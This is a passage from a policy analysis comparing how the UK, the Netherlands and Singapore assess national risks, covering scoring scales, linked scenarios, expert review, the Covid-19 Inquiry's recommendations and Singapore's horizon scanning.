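The lead department scores the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within five years, or within two years if it is malicious, such as a terrorist or cyber attack. For malicious risks, analysts weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability.

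Impact has seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, and international order. Assessors score each from 0 to 5 and combine the results into one number, which is mainly determined by the most severe consequences. They score likelihood separately, so a risk can have a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5. The table gives the likelihood bands and two of the impact measures from the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025).

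| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

In 2023 the government put the likelihood of a national grid failure at 1–5% and rated its impact 5, or catastrophic, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. As of 2026, the government still considers such a failure unlikely but catastrophic.

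The same chart shows the likelihood of accidents over five years and of attacks over two. If an accident and an attack each have a 5% chance within their own period, the accident has about a 1% chance per year and the attack about 2.5%. If the attack's annual chance stayed the same for five years, its chance over that time would be 12%, enough to move it up a band. The government uses the shorter period because malicious threats change quickly, which is a sensible reason not to forecast them five years ahead. But the chart is supposed to allow like-for-like comparison, and the different periods make attacks look less likely than accidents with the same annual chance.

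The top impact score also has no ceiling, so an explosion that kills 1,001 people and a pandemic that makes half the population ill both score 5. The scale is good enough for sorting national emergencies, but not for distinguishing them from a global catastrophe.

The likelihood bands could show a link between two risks if someone scored them as a pair. In the earlier example, a gas shortage and a food shortage had a 0.25% chance of happening together if they were independent and a 1.5% chance if they were linked. The first figure gets a likelihood score of 2 and the second a 3, the same score a national blackout received in 2023. A double shortage could therefore deserve its own entry, but the 2025 register scores no such pairs.

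### Expert panels and publication

Outside experts then challenge the scores. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government (2025) reported that it had set up five advisory groups by July 2025 and planned three more. Their subjects include human welfare, behavioural science, security and essential services. A group on essential services reviews entries from many departments, so it can notice when their assumptions conflict. For example, the energy department might expect water supplies to last three days in a blackout, while the water entry is based on one day.

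The entry for water failure suggests that this kind of checking can matter a great deal. The impact score for a failure of water infrastructure rose from 1 in the 2025 register to 5 in 2026. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) attributes the increase to further analysis, which found much more significant effects on essential services than officials had expected. On the economic scale, a move from 1 to 5 is an increase from millions of pounds to tens of billions. Water failure and a pandemic are now the two most severe risks in the register, according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from the BCI, a professional body for business continuity.

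The process corrected the water score, which is encouraging, but the original error was large. Other entries may have the same fault if nobody has yet studied their knock-on effects as closely.

Since the 2025 edition, the Cabinet Office has updated entries on a rolling basis, without waiting for a complete new assessment. It added lessons from the Iberian blackout to the grid entry. The UK government's *NESO’s North Hyde report*, a response to an inquiry into a substation outage near London, stated that the likelihood of a total power failure in Great Britain remained low.

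The government leaves a few highly sensitive risks out of the published version and combines others into groups, each plotted at the average of its members' scores. Averaging the scores can understate the danger. Suppose one attack would cost £50 billion, a score of 5, and another £500 million, a score of 3. Their average cost is about £25 billion, which also scores 5, but the average of the scores is 4. Outside researchers can't undo the averaging, so they can't check how the attacks in a group relate to each other.

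### What the eight linked scenarios are

The 2026 register contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, 95 in total. The previous edition had 89, and the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* announced seven additions and one removal, which matches the new total.

"Linked" appears to mean variants of the same risk, rather than one risk leading to another. A number followed by a letter marks one of several scenarios for a single risk. On the 2026 chart, five numbers have letters and cover thirteen scenarios, a difference of eight. This matches the figure, though the government's guide does not explain it this way. The 2025 edition has the same pattern and names the scenarios as follows.

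| Risk | Scenarios | Extra entries |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity failure | National grid; one region | 1 |
| Technology failure in finance | Major retail bank; critical market infrastructure | 1 |
| Flooding | Coastal; river; surface water | 2 |
| Animal disease | Foot and mouth; avian flu; African horse sickness; African swine fever | 3 |
| Plant pests | *Xylella fastidiosa*; *Agrilus planipennis* | 1 |

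The government adds a scenario when it would have substantially different effects or need significantly different planning. For example, it has separate scenarios for national and regional electricity failures, which score 5 and 3 for impact. The Cabinet Office's *Regional failure of the electricity network* explains that severe winds could cause a regional failure by bringing down overhead cables. Planners can respond to a regional failure with crews and generators from elsewhere in the country, but in a national blackout no other region has power to spare.

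The letters do not show how likely the variants are to happen together. For example, one winter storm could cause coastal flooding, river flooding and a regional power cut, which are three entries with separate scores.

The text of the entries describes real links between risks. In its 2026 guide, the government warns that a national power failure could set off a "domino effect" across water, communications and transport, and advises companies to check how their plans would work if power and water failed at the same time. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* complained that the word "cascading" appeared only twice in the 2023 register. The word count is weak evidence, since the grid entry described a cascade, whatever term it used. But companies that have to prepare for two failures at once would find it useful to know how likely that is.

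The Cabinet Office removed only one risk in 2026, the disruption of Russian gas supplies to Europe, on the grounds that the UK now relies less on Russian gas. But high gas prices closed Britain's fertiliser plants in 2021, and a disruption abroad can raise prices even for a country that buys no Russian gas. Other entries, such as failure of the gas supply, may cover part of this indirect dependence, but the removal could still lead assessors to overlook the rest.

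### How planners use the scores

Emergency planners mostly prepare for consequences, which many risks share. The Cabinet Office turns the worst-case scenarios into planning assumptions, then assesses whether the country has enough of the capabilities it would need. A store of generators, for example, is useful after a storm, a cyber attack or a technical fault. Planning this way uses money efficiently, but a store that is large enough for a flood or a blackout may be too small if both happen at the same time.

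If the grid failed, the energy department would work with the National Energy System Operator, which runs the electricity system, to restore power. Other departments would deal with the effects on their own sectors, such as hospitals or schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate them. The Cabinet Office has written an internal plan for each catastrophic risk, with thresholds for when it should take over. Boards that it chairs jointly with lead departments review the plans and can send problems to a ministerial committee, the National Security Council (Resilience). A risk whose impact score rises substantially becomes a priority for national exercises.

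Local planners use the same approach. England has 38 local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and others, and each area has a community risk register. Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) places 58 risks on the same five likelihood bands and rates each as low, moderate, severe or critical. Specialist bodies use the method too. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) sets out worst-case scenarios for health hazards and scores them from 1 to 5.

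The NSRA therefore clearly affects plans and exercises. Its effect on spending is harder to establish, because a high score does not require a department to buy anything or the Treasury to pay for it. Officials now have a ministerial committee where they can raise the earlier problem of the energy safeguard that mostly benefits the food sector, but the problem remains.

### The Chronic Risks Analysis

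The NSRA leaves out chronic risks, long-running pressures that wear a society down. They last appeared in the public register in 2020. The government argues that likelihood and impact scores work less well for systemic, enduring pressures. There is little point, for example, in estimating the chance that climate change will happen within five years.

Officials assess these pressures separately, using methods from futures research and systems thinking. The first results were classified, but in July 2025 the UK government published its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It covers 26 risks in seven themes: security, technology and cybersecurity, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. The risks include antimicrobial resistance, reliance on global supply chains, disinformation and the effects of artificial intelligence. It also has a chapter on issues that cut across the themes.

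The two assessments are connected by a rule that whenever a department updates an acute risk, it must provide evidence of how chronic risks show up in, interact with and worsen that risk. For example, a pandemic would kill more people if antibiotics no longer worked against the bacterial infections that follow a virus, and climate change makes floods and wildfires more frequent and severe.

This is the closest the British system comes to a duty to assess interactions. It resembles Lawrence and colleagues' distinction between slow stresses and sudden triggers. The task is manageable, since checking 26 chronic risks against 95 acute ones takes 2,470 judgements, about as many as a cross-impact matrix of fifty events.

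However, the rule only requires each department to consider its own risk. Suppose the health department finds that reliance on global supply chains makes a medicine shortage more likely, and the food department finds the same for a food shortage. Both have followed the rule, but someone at the centre still has to compare the two entries to notice the common cause.

### The COBR Directorate, its software and its red team

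That job would fall to the COBR Directorate, which the government formed in 2025. COBR is short for the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, where ministers and officials meet during emergencies. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes the directorate as a merger of the Resilience Directorate, which worked on long-term preparation, and the COBR Unit, which worked on immediate crises.

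One unit has good reasons to handle both risk assessment and crisis response. The people who handled the last crisis know which assumptions failed, and lead departments are more likely to answer a unit that will run the next response. But emergencies can crowd out slower work. Between the summers of 2025 and 2026, the government's central crisis structures dealt with heatwaves, terrorist attacks, three damaging storms, a meningitis outbreak, a hantavirus outbreak on a ship, and the effects of war in the Middle East. An analyst assigned to compare entries on medicine and food could easily spend most of such a year on emergencies instead.

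The Cabinet Office is also developing software called the Risk and Insight Navigator, or RaIN. It holds a digital version of the NSRA and lets users view the risks and analyse the connections between them. Departments are meant to update their entries directly. In July 2025 only Cabinet Office teams had access, and the UK government was testing the software before giving it to the departments that own risks.

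The 95 risks form 4,465 pairs, more than anyone can keep in mind, and RaIN could solve that problem. If users could search for every entry that assumes working phones, they would find many of the links. Its value beyond that depends on what departments enter. If they record a connection only as a line between two entries, the software can show an official that gas affects food, but it can't calculate the chance of a shortage of both unless someone estimates how strong the link is.

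In 2026, a red team, a group appointed to look for weaknesses, challenged the National Capabilities Assessment, a separate internal review of whether the government is ready for the worst-case scenarios. It was the first group dedicated to challenging the assessment, and the Government Office for Science supported it. After sessions on all 23 response capabilities, the Cabinet Office reported that it was acting on "systemic findings" but did not describe them.

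The red team is an improvement, because departments have a reason to overrate their own readiness. But the capabilities assessment takes its scenarios from the NSRA. If the grid scenario omits a dependency, such as water treatment's need for chemicals from a factory that has also lost power, a department could pass the assessment and still fail in a blackout.

### The proposals of 2021

Two reports in 2021 called for a stronger centre. *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published that December by a House of Lords committee on risk assessment and planning, found the government's process too secretive and too weak on risks that are unlikely, long-term or connected to others. It proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a government chief risk officer.

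The government accepted some of the criticism. It now looks five years ahead for non-malicious risks, and in the ministerial foreword to the 2023 *National Risk Register* it promised to be more open than ever about the dangers the country faced. In 2022 it announced a head of resilience rather than creating a chief risk officer.

*Future Proof*, a 2021 report by Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had also proposed a chief risk officer. The proposal followed the "three lines of defence" model that banks and other large companies use. The first line is the people who own a risk and manage it day to day. The second is a central risk team that sets standards and challenges the owners. The third is independent audit, which checks whether the owners and the central team have done their jobs.

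For a grid failure, the energy department would be the first line. The chief risk officer would be the second, and could send the department's entry back if its assumptions about water conflicted with the water entry. Auditors independent of both would be the third. The Cabinet Office already does some second-line work. The main change would be to make a named official responsible for finding what departments have missed, including links between their risks, and accountable for failing to find it.

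A chief risk officer would still depend on departments for information, and ministers might feel less responsible for risks that now seemed to be someone else's job. The model also has a poor record in banking. Large banks had three lines of defence before the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the system had given them a misplaced sense of security. A chief risk officer whom ministers could ignore would probably give a government the same misplaced sense of security.

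### Capability instead of likelihood

The Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the NSRA's method. In its 2023 report, the Academy called for more than one scenario per risk and more attention to how risks depend on each other. Its most radical proposal was to plot impact against the country's capability to respond instead of likelihood.

One argument for focusing on capability rather than likelihood is that little is known about how likely rare events are. Great Britain has never had a national blackout, so an estimate of 1–5% is largely a judgement. Officials can measure capability much better, for example by counting generators or the hours of battery power at phone exchanges. They can also improve capability, but often can't reduce likelihood. A likelihood score of 1 also makes it easier for a busy minister to disregard a risk.

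But a chart without likelihood can also mislead. Suppose two risks would each cost £10 billion and the country is equally unprepared for both. They would appear in the same place on the chart even if one had a 20% chance and the other 0.1%, giving expected costs of £2 billion and £10 million. A government that can afford to prepare for only one needs at least a rough estimate of how likely each is.

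The proposal would help planners with interacting risks even if it kept likelihood. By listing the capabilities each scenario needs, they can see when two scenarios need the same soldiers or generators, without using a probability. Showing all three measures would keep this benefit and the information about likelihood, but it would make the chart more complicated.

The government has not adopted the proposal, but by July 2025 it had begun work with the Academy on a pilot. The pilot will cover the impact of a broader range of scenarios and the country's capabilities against them. A group of academics and industry experts was to advise on the method.

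### The Covid-19 Inquiry and the lead departments

Covid-19 showed what can go wrong with a single worst-case scenario. Before 2023, the register's pandemic scenario was an influenza-like illness, and officials expected a flu plan to work for most other diseases that spread through the air. The Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 1 report, published in July 2024, found that this had left the country prepared for the wrong pandemic. The Inquiry recommended a wider range of scenarios, with analysis of how risks combine, how long-term and short-term risks interact, which people are most vulnerable, and what the country can handle.

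The government has made some of these changes. Its pandemic planning now covers all five routes of transmission. It has also built a tool that estimates how many people are especially vulnerable to selected risks. In the summer of 2026, a review of the whole method was still under way.

The government and the Inquiry disagreed more sharply about who should be in charge. The government rejected the recommendation to abolish lead departments for whole-system emergencies. It argued that the body responsible for a sector every day has the expertise, contacts and legal tools, and that duplicating it at the centre would create confusion about who was doing what. As a compromise, it gave the Cabinet Office joint leadership of each whole-system risk.

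This defence is convincing for the response to a blackout, since restarting power stations is not a job for the Cabinet Office, but it is less convincing for assessment. The energy department's contacts with grid engineers help it judge how the power might fail, but not what would happen to dialysis patients on the third day without power. Joint leadership helps if the Cabinet Office uses it to question the scenario as well as the response plan.

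The Inquiry also asked for an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness for whole-system emergencies and assess the state of planning. The government agreed that it needed more independent scrutiny, partly to avoid groupthink, but decided against a new body. It said that the National Audit Office, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee and the NSRA's own experts already examine its work.

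The government promised expert panels instead. The UK Resilience Academy, a training body, convenes them on the Cabinet Office's instructions, and someone from outside government chairs each one. The panels read planning documents, interview officials and make recommendations. The government has said it will publish their conclusions and what it did in response, subject to security restrictions.

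Panels cost less than a permanent body, don't need a new law, and can be chaired by a specialist in the risk under review. However, the Cabinet Office decides when its own examiners meet, and a future minister could stop the panels without asking Parliament. The promise to publish a response is valuable, but it is a policy and not a legal duty.

The panels will also consider the whole-system risks one at a time, so one panel might examine a blackout and another a pandemic, but neither would be asked to consider what happens if the power fails while hospitals are full. The government could fix this with few extra resources by giving one panel a compound event to examine.

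Progress has been slower than planned. In July 2025, the government expected the panels to start work in April 2026. It ran a pilot in December 2025, but in July 2026 the Cabinet Office still described it as preparation for launching the full programme.

In autumn 2026, a second House of Lords committee, on national resilience, found that plans too often dealt with single risks rather than cascading crises, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks and Major Crises*. It asked for a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience and a national strategy within six months. It also wanted the prime minister to report to Parliament every year on the country's readiness, as the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad's *تقرير برلماني بريطاني يحذر* reported. The Cabinet Office replied that it would review the recommendations and mentioned existing measures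 such as its "Be Ready" campaign, which may well help families through a power cut but does not address the committee's complaint about how departments plan.

### What the new method has yet to settle

The government is reviewing the NSRA's method and will apply the results starting in 2027. The Cabinet Office reported in July 2026 that the review aims to include the guidance on vulnerable people, make sure the analysis is robust, and consider multiple scenarios for each risk. A year earlier, the government had also promised to better understand what drives risks and how they depend on each other.

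Officials still have to decide how many scenarios each risk should have and which one goes on the chart. They also have to decide whether capability replaces likelihood, appears beside it or stays in a separate document. The pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering should help with that decision. It is unclear whether attacks and accidents will keep their different time periods.

The hardest choice is whether to score links between risks at all. More scenarios would make scoring harder, because three for each of the 95 entries would produce 285 scenarios and 40,470 pairs. But the Cabinet Office could start with the six entries that have the highest impact score on the public chart. These form only fifteen pairs, some of which could be ruled out quickly. Someone would then have to take responsibility for the rest, and under the lead-department model, most pairs would fall to two departments.

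## Netherlands: a network of research institutes and intelligence services

The Dutch government assigns risk assessment to a cross-domain unit, the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts. Seven organisations write the scenarios together and bring in outside experts to score them. In Britain, the department responsible for a risk both writes and scores the scenario.

The Dutch cabinet began assessing risks this way in 2007, when it adopted its first national security strategy. According to RIVM, the national public health institute, the network has done the analysis since 2011. It published an assessment every year until 2014, and broader ones in 2016, 2019 and 2022.

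### Seven members and one client

The network has seven members. RIVM covers disease and the environment, TNO does applied science, the Clingendael Institute studies international relations, and SEO Amsterdam Economics studies the economy. WODC is the justice ministry's research centre. The other two members are intelligence services, the civilian AIVD and the military MIVD. The members can call on a wider group of universities, companies, consultancies and safety regions, the regional bodies that prepare for emergencies.

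A small secretariat at RIVM manages the work, and a separate group maintains the method. All seven members share responsibility for quality, according to the network's *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2022). The National Coordinator for Security and Counterterrorism (NCTV), part of the justice ministry, commissioned that edition.

RIVM explains that national security involves too many disciplines for one institute, and that a network also provides continuity and preserves knowledge. Another advantage over the British system is that no ministry scores its own risks. Having the intelligence services as members should also ease the conflict between access and independence. Their analysts can correct a scenario about sabotage without revealing how they know, and the network can still publish the score.

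The network is only partly independent of government, however. Both intelligence services answer to ministers, RIVM is an agency of the health ministry, and WODC belongs to the same ministry as the network's client, the NCTV. *The Netherlands’ Grand Security Strategy scrutinized* (De Wit, 2025) describes the analysts as independent but also as working under the NCTV's direction. The network depends on the NCTV to order the next assessment. It has no authority over policy, and its report leaves the choice of priorities to the government.

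### How a scenario gets its score

The 2022 assessment has more than 60 scenarios in nine themes, such as infectious diseases, cyber threats and economic threats. Each scenario is a short story illustrating a threat, and it need not be the worst plausible version. For example, one terrorism scenario has a lone attacker and another has several coordinated attacks. The assessment also includes two pandemics, one of influenza and one of a new respiratory virus, whereas the British register relied on an influenza-like illness before 2023.

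In January and February 2022, experts met, mostly online, to judge how far each scenario would harm six national interests:

- territorial security
- physical safety
- economic security
- ecological security
- social and political stability
- the international legal order and stability

The network divides these into 18 criteria. Physical safety, for example, covers deaths, serious injuries and chronic illness, and a lack of basic necessities. The experts give each relevant criterion a class from A (limited) to E (catastrophic) and also assign the scenario's likelihood to one of five classes.

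| Class | Likelihood within five years | Deaths | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | under 0.05% | under 10 | under €50 million |
| B | 0.05–0.5% | 10–100 | up to €500 million |
| C | 0.5–5% | 100–1,000 | up to €5 billion |
| D | 5–50% | 1,000–10,000 | up to €50 billion |
| E | 50–100% | over 10,000 | over €50 billion |

The Dutch assessment uses the same five-year period for attacks and accidents, which avoids the distortion in the British chart. But its likelihood bands are so wide that scenarios with chances of 6% and 45% both count as "likely".

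Some harms, such as damage to the democratic system, have no natural unit, so the experts consider five elements: political representation, public administration, public order, the courts, and constitutional rights. The class rises with the number of elements affected and the severity and duration of the harm.

Scores also depend on the choice of scenario. In the previous assessment, the sea flooded the Randstad, the urban area that includes Amsterdam and Rotterdam. In the 2022 scenario, it flooded Flevoland and part of the north instead. The impact was still rated catastrophic, but the likelihood rose by one class, even though the danger from the sea had not increased by nearly that much.

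### An attack on a cloud provider

One of the highest-placed scenarios in 2022 was an attack on a cloud service provider, a company that stores data and runs software for other organisations. The experts rated it likely, meaning a 5–50% chance within five years, and gave it the maximum score for harm to digital infrastructure.

Under the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's scoring guide from the previous round, *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Geïntegreerde risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2019), experts establish how many essential information services the attack disrupts, how much of each service, and for how long. These services include the population register, electronic identification, payment infrastructure and the control systems of critical infrastructure. Disruption gets the top grade if more than a quarter of a service is lost for over a week. If five or more services reach that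 grade, the score is E, the maximum. The network used a newer guide in 2022, so the exact thresholds may have changed.

The experts then scored the other criteria. Under the 2019 guide, households that lose internet access count towards disruption of daily life, and public distrust counts towards another criterion. But the cloud attack had "barely" any effects beyond digital infrastructure, according to the 2022 report.

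That is surprising, because if payments and industrial control systems failed for a week, people would have trouble buying food and factories would stop. The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts acknowledged that it was hard to tell which vital processes a cyber attack would disrupt. The low scores on the other criteria may therefore reflect a lack of knowledge about cascades rather than a finding that the effects would be small.

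Even so, the cloud attack's overall rating was "very serious", the second-highest class. The 2022 report doesn't include the formula or the weights that combine the 18 criteria, but a hypothetical rule shows how much they can affect the rating. Suppose the classes A to E count as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, blanks count as 0, and all the criteria have equal weight. One E and seventeen blanks average about 556, which is closer to D than to C, so the attack is very serious. If the digital criterion has a weight of one-fiftieth instead of one-eighteenth, the average falls to 200 and the attack is only serious. If the classes count from 1 to 5 instead, with equal weights, the average is 0.3, which is below the lowest class.

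### Links that change a score and links that don't

The network scored two electricity failure scenarios. It rated a "nationwide blackout" as likely (at least 5%) with a serious impact, and "chain effects of a power outage" as unlikely (0.05–0.5%) with a very serious impact. If every outage with chain effects starts as a nationwide blackout, at most one blackout in ten would have them.

In 2023 the British government rated a national grid failure as less likely (1–5%) than the Dutch did, but catastrophic. The difference may come partly from the grids themselves, but it also comes from how each country writes its scenarios. The British entry includes the cascade, whereas the Dutch put it in a separate scenario. The Dutch approach gives planners both a bad version and a much worse one, but an official who reads only the blackout entry may underestimate the danger.

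A cascade can change a Dutch score if the writers include it in a scenario, but links between scenarios don't change any scores. The network discusses those links in chapters that follow the overall risk diagram. It picks out four subjects that connect many threats: climate change, the energy transition, tensions in society, and hybrid threats, in which a state combines tools such as disinformation and cyber attacks while staying below the threshold of war. Climate change, for example, is a common cause of drought and wildfires, but the diagram shows the two separately, and no interaction matrix records how strong the link is.

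The most detailed example is an imagined Russian campaign to keep Finland out of NATO, which Finland has since joined. Russia first inflames the Dutch debate about refugees, then launches a cyber attack on infrastructure to distract the Netherlands, and finally occupies a Finnish airbase while European governments hesitate.

Each step resembles a scenario that the experts had scored. The scenario for the first is very likely. For the second, the network suggests a ransomware attack on a telecoms provider, which its diagram shows as very unlikely (under 0.05%). The scenario for the third, the occupation of an EU member state, is unlikely (at most 0.5%). If the three were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be at most 1 in 400,000 (0.0005 × 0.005). If they were steps in one campaign, that chance could be as high as the chance of the least likely step, 1 in 2,000. The network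 warned that such activities could do more harm together than separately, but it did not estimate the chance of the whole campaign.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a real example of a common cause, and it came before the network published its assessment in July. In an afterword, the network wrote that the war had made several scenarios more likely, including a rift within the EU, and potentially those about dependence on imported oil and gas. It did not change the scores, because that would have required new scenarios and new expert sessions. This kept the method consistent, but some of the likelihoods were already out of date when the assessment was published.

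### Criticism of the weighting and scoring

The network uses a form of multi-criteria analysis, which scores very different kinds of harm separately and then combines them. In *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?* (2013), the fullest published critique, Vlek praised the thoroughness of the Dutch work but questioned how scientifically solid its results were. Several of his objections still apply to the 2022 edition, though the method has changed since he wrote.

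Vlek objected that the diagram makes readers compare scenarios that have little in common. In 2022, a nationwide blackout shared a cell with the break-up of Bosnia-Herzegovina, and a lone terrorist shared one with foreign venture capital in Dutch start-ups. The network would answer that the exercise is meant to put unlike threats on a common scale, because a government has to divide its money between them. That is a fair point, but a minister deciding whether to spend the next €10 million on power lines or on diplomacy in the Balkans would learn very little from seeing both scenarios in the same cell.

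He also found the scoring of impacts too rigid. On the Caribbean islands of the Kingdom, for example, a disaster that left a few dozen people in need of medical care could overwhelm the local hospital, but it would not count as a major impact because the scale uses absolute numbers. The network itself pointed this out and wrote a separate report on the islands.

He also criticised the mixture of methods for estimating likelihood. The 2019 guide still had separate procedures for accidents, deliberate acts and gradual processes. An expert can estimate the likelihood of some natural disasters from past records, but for a deliberate attack may have to decide whether there is "some indication" that it will happen, which corresponds to the 5–50% band. The percentages look equally precise on the diagram, although some are verbal judgements converted into numbers.

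Vlek called the use of the formula "probability × effect" half-hearted. In 2022 the network went further and said that it did not select the greatest combined risks by multiplying the two. It described the selection as qualitative, and it highlighted nine scenarios:

| Position on the diagram | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Likely, very serious | Heat and drought; hurricane; fossil energy imports; cloud attack |
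| Very likely, serious | Wildfires; trade disruption; Russian hybrid operations; flu epidemic |
| Somewhat likely, catastrophic | Pandemic of a new respiratory virus |

All nine scenarios lie on the same diagonal of the diagram. Each class is usually about ten times the one below it, so moving up one class in impact and down one in likelihood leaves the product roughly unchanged. The nine are therefore almost exactly the scenarios the network would have picked by multiplying impact by likelihood. That makes the selection easier to defend than the network's description of it, but it also means the result depends on the unpublished weights. Under the invented rule above, a lower weight for digital harm would have removed the cloud attack from the list.

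Choosing the weights is a political question as well as a technical one, because someone has to decide how many deaths are as bad as a serious violation of constitutional rights. Earlier assessments used "preference profiles", or alternative sets of weights. In *The validity of the preference profiles used for evaluating impacts*, a study in WODC's report series, Willis, Potoglou and colleagues examined whether the profiles were valid and how best to develop a representative set. Vlek worried more generally that experts could pre-empt decisions that belong to politicians, and recommended an external review of the main parts of the assessment.

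Two issues later, the same journal published a response by Pruyt, Wijnmalen and Bökkerink, *What Can We Learn from the Evaluation of the Dutch National Risk* (2013). Bökkerink was close to the method, since the Ministry of Security and Justice's *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities* (2012) lists him as a ministry official.

The 2022 edition partly addresses the concern about politics. The network says its diagram can be read by likelihood, by impact or by both together, and it tells readers not to fixate on the nine scenarios. Ministers can choose among these readings, but the weights already affect the two that include impact.

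### From the assessment to the 2023 strategy

The government published a new national security strategy on 3 April 2023, nine months after the assessment. Advisers at the justice ministry and the NCTV told De Wit that the assessment had been crucial to the strategy. The drafters also used separate official assessments of terrorism, cybersecurity and hostile states. They asked the network for a further analysis of the war in Ukraine, which partly made up for the unchanged scores.

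The NCTV coordinated the drafting. A core group that included the foreign, health and economic ministries wrote the first texts, and a wider group that included the finance and education ministries then commented on them. Directors from the ministries reviewed the result before it went to the cabinet. The government also held sessions with experts and focus groups with citizens, which partly addresses Vlek's complaint that the process left out the people affected.

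The strategy has three goals and twelve lines of action, including better pandemic preparedness, digital resilience and protection for vital infrastructure. These match threats in the assessment, but that doesn't prove the assessment led to them. Ministers would probably have included pandemics and infrastructure without it. The country had just been through Covid-19 and the 2021 Limburg floods, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, had promised the strategy during a parliamentary debate on support for Ukraine.

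An earlier assessment provides better evidence of influence. Mennen and van Tuyll (2015), in *Dealing with future risks in the Netherlands*, report that scoring a flu pandemic showed that it could cripple critical infrastructure. The government and infrastructure companies then wrote plans to keep working through one. At that time, a capabilities analysis followed the risk assessment and checked whether the country had the people, equipment and skills to cope. In 2022 the network left the equivalent check to a possible follow-up, so the assessment no longer included a direct route from a score to a plan.

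The strategy is weaker on funding. Departments have their own budgets for parts of it, but De Wit reports that the government has to carry it out without extra spending overall. A ministry that wants to protect another ministry's sector must therefore cut something else to pay for it. Parliament receives progress letters, so MPs can at least ask what has happened to each line of action.

### Updates since 2022

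The network published a shorter trend analysis in July 2024. It runs to 40 pages and found that most threats had grown, according to *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid juli 2024* (2024), a summary by the safety region VRBN. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch government said that the network saw a transition in four areas compared with 2022: geopolitics, climate mitigation and adaptation, technology, and the economy. The government set out its response to each. For geopolitics, it pointed to the strategy's existing line of action on hybrid conflict and preparing society.

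The trend analysis did not replace the full assessment. In June 2026, the Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) still described the 2023 strategy and its underlying risk assessment as the government-wide framework. The last three full editions of the assessment came out three years apart, so on that schedule a new one was due in 2025. The 2023 strategy runs until 2029, and the scores it relies on come from expert sessions held before the invasion of Ukraine.

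## Singapore: foresight and horizon scanning in the Prime Minister's Office

Singapore's assessments also failed to keep up with events, about twenty years before the Dutch network's did. The government's national scenarios each took about two years to finish, and they did not prepare it for a financial crisis, a terrorist plot or an epidemic. It responded by adding horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of new risks. It kept both the scenario work and the scanning in the Prime Minister's Office and linked them to the budget.

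### How the units grew

Singapore's Ministry of Defence began writing scenarios in the late 1980s, using a method from the oil company Shell. The ministry needed to think long-term because it had to plan equipment purchases 10 to 15 years ahead. In 1995 the government moved this work to a new Scenario Planning Office under the prime minister, according to the Public Service Division's official history, *Conversations for the Future* (2011).

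The office published its first national scenarios in 1997. Ministers already paid attention to geopolitics and the economy, so the office wrote about national identity. In "Hotel Singapore", the city is rich and cosmopolitan, but its citizens feel no more attached to it than guests do to a hotel. In "A Home Divided", people identify with their own community more than with the country.

Peter Ho, a senior defence official who later headed the civil service, came to think that scenarios mostly extended current trends and so missed sudden breaks from them. His examples were the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the SARS epidemic of 2003. The official history adds the arrests of members of the militant group Jemaah Islamiah in 2002. In 2004 the government launched the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme (RAHS) as part of the National Security Coordination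 Secretariat. That year it also created a framework for known risks, called whole-of-government integrated risk management. The Centre for Strategic Futures followed in 2009, to bring together scenario planning, horizon scanning and risk management and to test new methods.

### Scenarios, weak signals and known risks

The three strands address different questions, even about a single subject such as food, most of which Singapore imports. A national scenario might describe a world twenty years from now in which exporting countries keep their harvests for themselves. A horizon scanner might notice that one exporter has quietly begun to require licences for rice shipments. This is a weak signal, an early and ambiguous sign of change. Risk management would start from a danger everyone already recognises, an interruption of food supplies, and work out which agencies have to prepare for it.

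The risk framework is the part of this work that comes closest to assessing interacting risks. Officials identify risks, assess them, get decision-makers to accept the findings, and mobilise agencies to act. Ng's 2013 presentation from the Centre, *Whole-of-government integrated risk management in Singapore*, shows scenarios, horizon scanning and a National Security Risk Register as parts of this framework.

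In the first attempt, officials collected risks from every agency and drew the connections between them, but some senior decision-makers called the result an incomprehensible "spaghetti bowl". Later rounds covered only strategic risks that could affect several fields and threaten national survival or interests, and officials put each one on a short "risk card". The card for climate change shows it with four other risks, including a pandemic and a disruption of resource supplies. It uses circles sized by the extent of each risk, but has no figure for how much one risk raises another.

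Any unit that maps every link between dozens of risks is likely to produce a similarly tangled map. But Singapore's solution has a drawback, because it filters risks by importance before anyone has studied the links. The closure of two British fertiliser plants in 2021 might have been filtered out, although it threatened food processing across the country.

### How a signal reaches an agency

In *Integrating Foresight into Policy*, Brockmann (2013) interviewed Lock Pin Chew, then the director of RAHS, about how the programme worked. The Centre for Strategic Futures' February 2026 handbook, *Thinking About Tomorrow*, explains how to do similar work. Together they describe the process fairly completely.

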